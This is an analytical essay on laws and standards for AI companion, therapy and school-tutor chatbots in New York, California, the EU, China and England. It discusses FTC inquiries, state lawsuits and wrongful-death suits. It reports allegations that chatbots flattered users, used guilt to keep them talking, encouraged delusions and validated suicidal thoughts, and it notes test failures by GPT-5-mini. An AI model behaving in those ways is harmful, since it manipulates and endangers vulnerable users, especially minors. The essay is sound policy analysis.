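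New York's law, *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (New York State Senate, 2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers any generative AI system that gives ongoing, adaptive replies in ordinary language. A customer service bot or technical assistant is exempt only if it can't discuss anything else. The law lists twelve unsafe features, including flattery, personal opinions, signs of human emotion and any suggestion of a personal relationship.

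The companion chatbot told the student, "I care about you. I was hoping you'd write," and then asked about last week's quarrel with a roommate. If the student were under 18, this would break several of these rules. But the rules might also prohibit better replies. In the example of a warm handover, the chatbot began, "I'm glad you told me," and went on to state that it was an AI. A strict reader could still say that "glad" suggests a human emotion.

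*New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) quotes Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, who says that several of the law's categories are broad or undefined, which leaves it unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media calls the law the strongest of its kind in the country.

The New York bill's rule on memory may cause more trouble. It would bar a chatbot from using what a child said about their health or personal life more than twelve hours earlier, or in any previous session. This would stop a companion from using a child's secrets to deepen the attachment. It could also stop a chatbot from remembering that the child talked about suicide yesterday, which is the purpose of OpenAI's safety summaries. California's law makes an exception for information needed to keep the child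 safe, but the New York bill does not. New York's attorney general can write detailed rules, and it would be good to address this gap first.

New York also requires companies to check users' ages before offering the banned features. Companies can't rely only on a user's claim to be an adult, and they must offer at least one method that either needs no government ID or keeps the user anonymous. California lets companies either use age information from an app store or operating system or give all users the children's protections.

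The New York attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, and a court could order a company to destroy unlawfully obtained data and algorithms trained on it. Unlike California's law, New York's doesn't give families a right to sue.

### When a chatbot counts as a medical device

American law defines a medical device partly by its intended use. If a company intends its software to diagnose, treat, cure or prevent a disease, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can regulate it as a device and may require evidence of safety and effectiveness before it goes on sale. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating a disease.

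A chatbot sold to "treat major depression" is a medical device, while one sold to "help you handle everyday stress" may not be, even if both run on the same model and give the same replies. The FDA can consider a product's design and other evidence of the maker's intentions as well as its advertising, so calling a product "wellness" doesn't guarantee an exemption. But the distinction still gives companies a reason to avoid naming an illness, even if many of their customers have one.

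The FDA's advisers met in November 2025 to discuss generative AI devices for mental health. At that time the agency hadn't authorised any. If a company sells an unauthorised device, the FDA can send a warning letter or ask a court to stop the sales.

Adam's Law makes the wellness label less useful to companies in California. It bars companion chatbots from attempting to diagnose or treat a child unless the maker designed the chatbot for that purpose, the FDA regulates it as a device, and federal health privacy law covers it. A company that avoids FDA regulation by calling its product a wellness app would have to keep it from diagnosing or treating children. The restriction does not cover adults, so the label still matters a great deal for products that adults use.

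### Exploitation and manipulation

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban applies only if the exploitation materially distorts the person's behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It covers a system's effects as well as its objectives, so a company can violate it without intending to. For a large company, fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

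Suppose a companion app tells Maya, the bereaved 15-year-old, that it will be lonely if she goes to bed. Her age is one of the listed vulnerabilities, and the message is meant to change what she does. A regulator would also have to show that the message materially distorted her behaviour and was likely to cause significant harm. Months of lost sleep and neglected friends might meet that test, though one late night probably wouldn't. The evidence that chatbots cause such harm is still limited.

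The list doesn't include loneliness or grief. A bereaved adult would have to fit one of the three categories or rely on a separate ban on purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, which protects everyone but also requires significant harm. According to the Act's introductory text, these bans shouldn't affect lawful psychological treatment that meets medical standards.

In December 2025, China's internet regulator proposed draft rules for AI services that imitate human personalities and interact emotionally with users. If a user explicitly threatened suicide, a person would have to take over the conversation and the company would have to notify a guardian or emergency contact. The draft also called for a reminder after two hours of continuous use. Human takeover goes further than the referral that most American laws require, but it would need a large staff and intrude far more on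 private conversations.

### One general-purpose chatbot under these laws

Suppose Leah, 38, started using a general-purpose chatbot to fix spreadsheets. Since her divorce, she has talked to it for 25 minutes every night. It remembers her ex-husband's name and sometimes asks how she is sleeping. The company markets it as an assistant for work and everyday questions and never calls it therapy.

| Law | Does it cover this chatbot? | What it would do for Leah |
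|---|---|---|
| Illinois therapy law | Probably not, though "improve" is a broad word | Probably nothing |
| Nevada therapy law | Probably not | Probably nothing |
| Utah therapy law | Only if a reasonable person would think it can provide therapy | Perhaps disclosure and privacy protection |
| FDA device rules | Probably not, without an intended medical use | Nothing |
| California SB 243 | Probably | A crisis referral if she mentions suicide |
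| New York's 2025 law | Doubtful, because of the exemption for efficiency and research tools | Perhaps reminders and crisis referrals |
| Adam's Law, from July 2027 | Probably, but mainly for children | Nothing extra if the company knows she is an adult |
| New York's 2026 law, from January 2027 | Yes | Limits on affection and memory until it checks her age |
| EU AI Act | Yes, if it operates in the EU | Protection only from seriously harmful manipulation |

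The American entries assume that Leah lives in the state concerned. California's law would require the company to refer her to a crisis service if she mentioned suicide, but none of the state laws would clearly require it to do anything if she gradually stopped seeing her friends. A reminder every three hours would not appear in a 25-minute conversation.

If Leah were 15, the laws would protect her much more. Xu and colleagues criticise this group-based approach, since a bereaved adult can be in more danger than a contented teenager. The approach is easier to justify politically because fewer people object when a state limits what a child can use. But the laws leave companies to decide how to protect distressed adults from flattery and dependence.

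Business chatbots could also face rules written for companion chatbots. IAPP's *A view from DC* warns that a company's chatbot could meet Washington's definition of a companion just because the company uses it to build brand loyalty. A broad definition covers general-purpose chatbots, where much emotional support takes place, but it also makes a shop's conversational assistant harder to exclude.

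### Investigations and lawsuits

The Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, began an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025. It ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Character.AI and Google's parent Alphabet, to explain how they test their chatbots, make money from engagement and limit harm to children. The orders did not accuse any company of breaking the law.

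Levy reports that the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had harmed children and deceived adults in violation of consumer protection laws. Florida had sued in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) reports that the states accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe when it wasn't, and allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions and sometimes assisted suicide. OpenAI responded that it has strong protections for different age groups and wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry.

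Consumer protection law has an advantage in these cases because it applies whether or not ChatGPT counts as a therapist, companion or medical device. The states can argue about what OpenAI promised and delivered, and may not need to prove that the chatbot caused any particular death.

Families who sue over a death usually have to prove causation. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google after the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. She alleged that a chatbot had drawn him into an emotional and sexual relationship and that the app had failed to protect him when he expressed suicidal thoughts. Character.AI argued that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, barred the claims.

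In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the case to continue. She was not prepared at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. She did not decide whether the app had contributed to Sewell's death, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury could consider that question.

California named its new law after Adam Raine, who died by suicide in April 2025, aged 16. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts, gave him harmful information and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied causing his death. It said that he had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help.

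*A Victory for Children*, a press release from Senator Steve Padilla's office about Adam's Law, presents the family's allegation as fact when it says that Adam died "after coaching by ChatGPT". The allegation and OpenAI's reply could both be partly true, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline many times and still give dangerous replies in between. Chat logs can show what ChatGPT wrote, but not what Adam would have done without it.

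Seven more suits against OpenAI followed in November 2025. Four concerned deaths, and Allan Brooks brought one of the others. These cases could affect how chatbots are designed even if few reach a verdict, because companies may have to hand over internal test results that researchers would not otherwise see.

### Bans and product standards

California has tried both banning products and setting conditions for their sale. In 2025 the legislature passed AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering children a companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of certain harms (California Legislature, *Governor's Veto*, 2025). Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, arguing that it might amount to a total ban for minors.

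His concern was reasonable. A company can rarely show that a language model is incapable of giving a harmful reply, because the model can respond differently in every conversation. Adam's Law addresses some of the same harms but requires "reasonable measures" to prevent them. A careful company can meet that standard even if its chatbot occasionally gives a harmful reply. OpenAI supported the bill, which may mean the standard is workable or that it isn't very demanding.

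Bans on therapy chatbots are better justified than companies sometimes admit. One reason, which Iftikhar pointed out, is the lack of professional accountability. Another is that a tired or depressed person can't easily tell a tested treatment from a general model with a reassuring name.

The Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank, argues in *Nevada's ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* that the state could deny residents a safe and effective treatment. Some trials suggest modest benefits for depression, but the trials don't show that all therapy chatbots are safe or effective. The objection is strongest where a ban stops a clinic from using a tested chatbot under supervision, which is one of the safer ways to offer it.

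Restrictions could also push users towards less safe systems, as Xu and colleagues predict. In Illinois, users could easily switch to a general-purpose chatbot that the law probably doesn't cover and that may have no clinician involved. The prediction seems plausible, but nobody has shown how many people would switch. Some might instead see a therapist, call a friend or do nothing.

Researchers could test the prediction by comparing the change in general-purpose chatbot use for emotional support in Illinois with the change in similar states:

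estimated effect of the ban = change in Illinois − change in comparison states

If such use rose by 6 percentage points in Illinois and 4 elsewhere, the estimated effect would be 2 points. Researchers would also need to measure symptoms and crisis care, because switching is harmful only if people end up worse off.

The case against restrictions is much weaker when they stop chatbots from falsely claiming to be licensed, appealing to guilt or saying they have feelings, because the user still has a chatbot that can listen and help. A company might lose some engagement, and some users might prefer an app that claims to love them, but these drawbacks are smaller than losing access to support altogether.

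State laws may not survive in their present form. Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws Raise the Bar in Addressing AI Safety* describes a December 2025 executive order that created a federal task force to challenge state AI laws in court, including on free speech grounds. Unlike an act of Congress, the order can't override those laws by itself. New York's ban on flattery and personal opinions may be especially open to challenge because it regulates what a chatbot can say. Rules on age checks, audits and crisis protocols depend less on the content of individual replies, so they may be easier to defend.

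## Standards for AI in schools

Schools can act before there is a law on chatbots, because they choose which AI products their pupils use in class. England seems to have the most detailed guidance on what to look for. The UK Department for Education's *Generative AI*, a set of product safety standards last updated on 19 January 2026, covers topics ranging from passwords to flattery. The department wrote it mainly for companies that sell to schools and colleges, though schools can also use it to judge products.

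The 2026 update added sections on cognitive development, emotional and social development, mental health, and manipulation. Chantler-Hicks, in *AI used in schools should ‘detect signs of learner distress’*, reports that Bridget Phillipson, then education secretary, gave AI's imitation of human social cues as one reason for the changes. Phillipson argued that this imitation can lead children to trust AI too much and tell it too much, a particular concern for younger pupils and those with special educational needs.

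### Limits on a tutor's manner

Under the standards, an AI tutor shouldn't use "I" statements such as "I think". It should describe what it does, as in "this system generates suggestions from curriculum data". It also shouldn't have a name, avatar or character that could suggest a person. Both rules have an exception for time-limited role-play that serves a teaching purpose. For example, an AI French tutor could play a waiter called Luc for ten minutes.

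A ban on "I" is stricter than the transparent style that Kim and colleagues tested on adolescents. A chatbot that writes "I'm an AI, so I can't check on you tomorrow" discloses what it is but still uses "I". There is little evidence for banning the pronoun. The relationship-seeking chatbots that Kirk and colleagues tested did increase attachment, but they differed from the others in much more than a pronoun. Nobody seems to have tested the effect of "I" separately.

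The tutor also shouldn't invite pupils to talk about their feelings or private lives, for example by asking "How are things at home?" Its questions should stick to the learning task, as in "How did you get that answer?" It should also avoid phrases that could isolate a pupil, such as "You can trust me" or "No one else will understand".

The ban on manipulation covers products for teachers as well as pupils. It rules out flattery ("That's a brilliant idea - you should do it!"), unjustified confidence, pressure to keep up with classmates, and the use of guilt or fear to motivate. A product also shouldn't change how it responds when a pupil tries to leave. This rule has better evidence behind it than the others, because researchers have found companion apps using guilt when users try to leave and shown that it keeps them talking.

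Products need default time limits, with prompts to take a break and a hard limit that pupils can't bypass. When a pupil reaches the hard limit, the session ends until a teacher or administrator resets it. The department doesn't set a number of minutes. Teachers can override the limit if they record a reason, which will help pupils who type slowly but won't help those revising late at night, when no teacher is available.

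Other rules deal with the risk that a tutor comforts pupils in place of getting them to do the work. The tutor should start with hints, ask the pupil to try a step, and show a full solution only after the pupil has made a real effort. It should also report to teachers how often pupils ask it to do their thinking for them.

### Signs of distress and alerts to staff

Although it mustn't ask about feelings, the tutor has to watch for distress. The department's list of signs includes:

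- negative emotional cues in language or behaviour
- a sudden increase in requests for help
- mentions of suicide, self-harm or conditions such as depression and psychosis
- spikes in use at night
- phrases that suggest isolation, such as "no one will help"
- repeated refusal to end a session

For milder signs, the tutor can point the pupil to a support page. For more serious ones, it should alert the school's designated safeguarding lead, the member of staff responsible for child protection. It should also alert the lead when repeated disclosures suggest that a pupil is becoming emotionally dependent on the tutor. The school has to enter the lead's contact details during setup, and the supplier has to confirm them before the product goes live.

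The student who wrote "I failed the chemistry test and nobody cares about me" at one in the morning sent a message with a negative emotional cue and a phrase that suggests isolation, and sent it at night. A tutor that met the standards would direct the student to human help and might alert the safeguarding lead, who could find the student at school the next day. A general-purpose chatbot has no safeguarding lead to alert. However, the safeguarding lead is presumably asleep at one in the morning, and the standards require only that high-risk alerts arrive "within an agreed timescale".

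The standards' rule on memory is more sensible than the one in New York's bill. A product may remember what a pupil wrote only if the information is directly relevant to learning or necessary for monitoring. The monitoring exception should let an AI tutor take account of a pupil's earlier mention of suicide.

### Guidance without penalties

The standards apply only to England and, as Chantler-Hicks notes, are non-statutory. A company does not break the law by giving its tutor a name and a smiling face. In a written answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Primary Education*, the department said it "continues to encourage industry" to comply.

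Schools are under pressure to follow the standards. In its staff training material *Safe use of generative AI in education module 3* (2025), the Department for Education tells them always to do so. A supplier that ignores the standards could therefore lose sales, provided that schools can tell which products comply.

Some of the standards overlap with binding law. Data protection law limits what a company can do with a pupil's messages, and equality law forbids discrimination. The Online Safety Act requires the services it covers to protect children from content that encourages suicide or self-harm. But it covers generative AI only if users can share content with each other or if the service searches live websites, so a self-contained maths tutor may fall outside it. None of these laws contains the standards' rules on "I" statements or flattery.

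### Rewriting a friendly reply

A pupil tries x = 2 in the equation 3x + 5 = 20 and writes, "I'm so stupid at this." An ordinary friendly tutor could reply, "I'm sorry, that's a horrible feeling! I think you're doing brilliantly. Has today been rough, or is it just this question? Let's work it out together. What is 3x + 5 when x is 2?"

A reply that meets the standards might read, "Testing a number is a good way to start. If you put x = 2 into 3x + 5, is the result more or less than 20? A teacher or classmate can also help with equations like this."

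| Ordinary reply | Problem under the standards | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm sorry, that's a horrible feeling!" | Implies that the system has emotions, and may count as validation | None |
| "I think you're doing brilliantly." | An "I" statement and flattery | "Testing a number is a sound way to start." |
| "Has today been rough, or is it just this question?" | Invites a personal disclosure | "A teacher or classmate can also help with equations like this." |
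| "Let's work it out together." | Could suggest a companion | "Put x = 2 into 3x + 5." |

The new reply is better in one respect, because its praise refers to something the pupil did. The maths is the same. But the tutor ignores the fact that the pupil has just called themselves stupid. The human tutors who supervised LearnLM complained of something similar when pupils lost patience. The new reply also omits the question about the pupil's day, which an unhappy pupil might have answered.

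A supplier could restore some of the kindness with a sentence such as "Many people need several tries at equations like this." This probably complies, because it describes the equations and claims no feelings. Adolescents may still like it less, since most of those in Kim and colleagues' experiment preferred the relational style, but no experiment has shown that they would learn less from it.

### Noticing feelings without asking about them

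The department seems to want AI tutors to detect distress but leave it to a person to ask about it. These requirements are compatible, just as a librarian who sees a child crying can fetch a teacher without starting a counselling session.

The weakness is that the software has to infer whether a student is distressed. Requests for help and use at night both rise sharply before exams. If every frustrated message counted as a negative emotional cue, about 9% of students' messages to PyTutor, the programming tutor, would have contained one. A follow-up question would often clarify whether the student is distressed, but the rule against prompting emotional conversations seems to forbid asking one, so the safeguarding lead could get a lot of false alarms.

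Suicide is the hardest case. On a strict reading, a school's AI tutor couldn't ask a pupil directly about suicidal thoughts, as the chatbot did in the example of a warm handover. It could send an alert and show a helpline number, which is enough if someone responds quickly. If nobody does, the pupil has confided in the tutor and only been directed to a support page. The department could fix this with a narrow exception that lets a tutor ask about immediate safety after a pupil has mentioned suicide.

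The time limits could also cause problems here. Repeated refusal to end a session is on the list of warning signs, but a hard limit would end the session anyway. A supplier should make sure that a pupil in the middle of a disclosure at least sees how to reach a person before the screen locks.

### What "non-validating" means

When an AI tutor detects distress, the department wants the tutor's language to be "safe and supportive" but also "non-validating and non-pathologising". "Non-pathologising" presumably means that the tutor shouldn't tell a sad pupil that they have depression. "Non-validating" is harder to interpret, and the standards don't define it.

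Counsellors often validate a person's feelings before they question anything. People are more willing to reconsider a belief once they think the listener has understood them. If a "non-validating" requirement rules this out, AI tutors must skip a step that a school counsellor would probably start with.

It could also mean only that the tutor shouldn't endorse what the pupil believes. Suppose a pupil writes, "Everyone in my class hates me and no one will help." A tutor that replied, "You're right, they sound awful," would be confirming a claim it can't check. One that replied, "That sounds very lonely. Your form tutor can help, and so can a helpline," would accept the feeling without confirming the claim. This reading fits better with the demand for supportive language and matches the gentle disagreement that OpenAI trains its models to use.

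A cautious supplier will probably choose the stricter reading, because nobody will accuse a tutor of breaking the standards by being too dry. That would expose pupils to the harm from coldness that Xu and colleagues warn about. A clearer rule would be to acknowledge the feeling without confirming the belief.

Worked examples would help suppliers with cases like this. *Call for Submissions*, from the Oxford group AIEOU, asks people to illustrate imagined products that meet the standards, break them or fall in between. The examples will have no official force, but they could show where reasonable people read the same sentence in the standards differently.

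### Will monitored pupils still confide?

Products should record what pupils type and how the system responds. They should also give teachers reports on how long each pupil uses the product and how personal the conversations are, without showing what the pupil wrote. This protects some privacy, but a report that a pupil's use has become unusually emotional is itself sensitive.

The department points suppliers to the data regulator's code for children's services, under which companies should tell children clearly when they are being monitored. That is fair to pupils who don't realise their school might see what they type, but some won't confide in the AI once they know. They may talk to a teacher, keep quiet, or open a companion app on their own phone.

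Monitoring an AI tutor could connect more pupils with an adult even if it stopped many of them from confiding in the tutor. Suppose 100 pupils would tell an unmonitored tutor about suicidal thoughts, and 20 of them would then speak to an adult. If a monitored tutor alerts staff to 70% of the pupils who confide in it, monitoring connects more pupils with an adult as long as at least 29 of the 100 still confide (29 × 0.7 = 20.3).

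These numbers are illustrative, and they leave out alerts that make things worse and the comfort lost by pupils who stay silent. But the calculation suggests that monitoring could be worthwhile even if it puts off many pupils, provided staff act on the alerts.

An alert to a safeguarding lead also avoids the risk of tipping off an abusive parent.

### The EU's ban on emotion recognition

The European Union's AI Act is stricter about emotion detection. Since February 2025, it has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in schools and workplaces, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban doesn't bind schools in England, but a company that sells the same AI tutor in London and Dublin has to consider both sets of rules.

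The EU's ban on emotion recognition depends on the type of data used, so it conflicts less with what England asks for than it first appears to. The Act defines emotion recognition as working from biometric data, which means data about a person's physical or behavioural characteristics, such as the face or voice. European Commission guidelines published in February 2025 apply the same limit to the ban. It therefore covers inferring emotions from the way someone types, but not from the content of what they write.

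An AI tutor in Dublin can therefore treat the words "I'm so stupid at this" as a sign of distress, but it needs the medical or safety exception to infer frustration from the pupil's tone of voice. The Commission reads this exception narrowly and doesn't extend it to general monitoring of stress at work, so routine monitoring of pupils' moods probably wouldn't qualify either. Its guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's courts could disagree.

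The EU AI Act's ban on emotion recognition in schools covers inferences from biometric data, such as facial expressions, but not from typed text. This distinction is easier to apply than to defend. One reason for the ban is that people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, so a frown is weak evidence of what a pupil feels. But a typed "I don't get it" is also weak evidence, and a typed confession can reveal far more about a pupil than a frown.

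### Simpler advice and broader proposals

Singapore has advised against using chatbots for emotional support. This is much simpler than England's approach and requires no monitoring, but it depends on people following the advice, and pupils with nobody else to confide in may be the least likely to do so.

The EDSAFE AI Alliance, a coalition that works on AI in education, uses a framework of safety, accountability, fairness and efficacy. Including efficacy is useful because an AI tutor could follow all of England's rules on wording and still teach badly. Researchers at Brookings, an American think tank, have proposed that AI for children should be less sycophantic and challenge them more. England's ban on flattery serves the same purpose, but a tutor that stops flattering pupils may not get any better at challenging them.

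### Compliance and certification

Little public evidence shows how many products meet the English standards, and apparently none shows whether pupils are better off with those that do. Tim Davies of Connected by Data, which ran discussions with pupils that fed into the update, suspects that many tools in schools fall short. In *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations*, he points out that suppliers often build on general models that lean towards sycophancy and quick answers. The SafeTutors results make his suspicion plausible, since GPT-5-mini usually failed the relationship tests in long, deliberately difficult conversations.

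Some suppliers have published assessments of their own products. 2Simple's *Purple Mash AI Alignment with DfE Generative AI* describes a text-only product with a restricted educational purpose and compulsory review by teachers. If the company's description is accurate, pupils have fewer chances to form a bond with this product than with an open-ended tutor.

The EDDS Institute, which has audited ten education platforms, told Parliament that checks based on documents don't show whether a system is safe in real use. It wants independent audits of how systems behave. The institute has an interest in recommending audits because it carries them out, but its argument is sound. A supplier can fully document a distress detector without knowing how many distressed pupils it misses, and the standards set no maximum for missed cases.

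Davies reports that pupils in the discussions wanted proof that tools were safe, accurate and fair before schools used them. They expected the government to provide that assurance, and they wanted a say in the decisions.

The UK government has moved slowly towards standards for AI in schools. 5Rights Foundation's *UK government declines to introduce EdTech standards as classroom tech expands unchecked* reports that ministers rejected schools bill amendments that would have introduced clear standards, and agreed only to "consider consulting" on certification for generative AI. That consultation began in November 2026. Lucas (2026), in *Ed tech certification scheme*, reports that the Department for Education would run the scheme itself, with a focus on safety, and that taking part could become a legal requirement if too few companies joined. According to Tes' *DfE sets out edtech safety standards*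 (2026), companies would have to design products to "minimise the risk of emotional or developmental harm to children".

A week later, the government's position became less clear. Tes' *AI chatbots should not be used in schools, says minister* (2026) reports that the minister Paul Waugh ruled out chatbots in schools when answering a Conservative question about the "Wild West of AI chatbots". If he meant all chatbots, his answer conflicts with the standards, which cover products including chatbots and personal tutors, but he may have meant only general-purpose chatbots.

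Certification would be most useful if the department tested how products behave in long conversations, including ones where a pupil gradually reveals that something is wrong. It could then publish how often each product missed the signs, how often it raised a false alarm, and how long its alerts took to reach staff.
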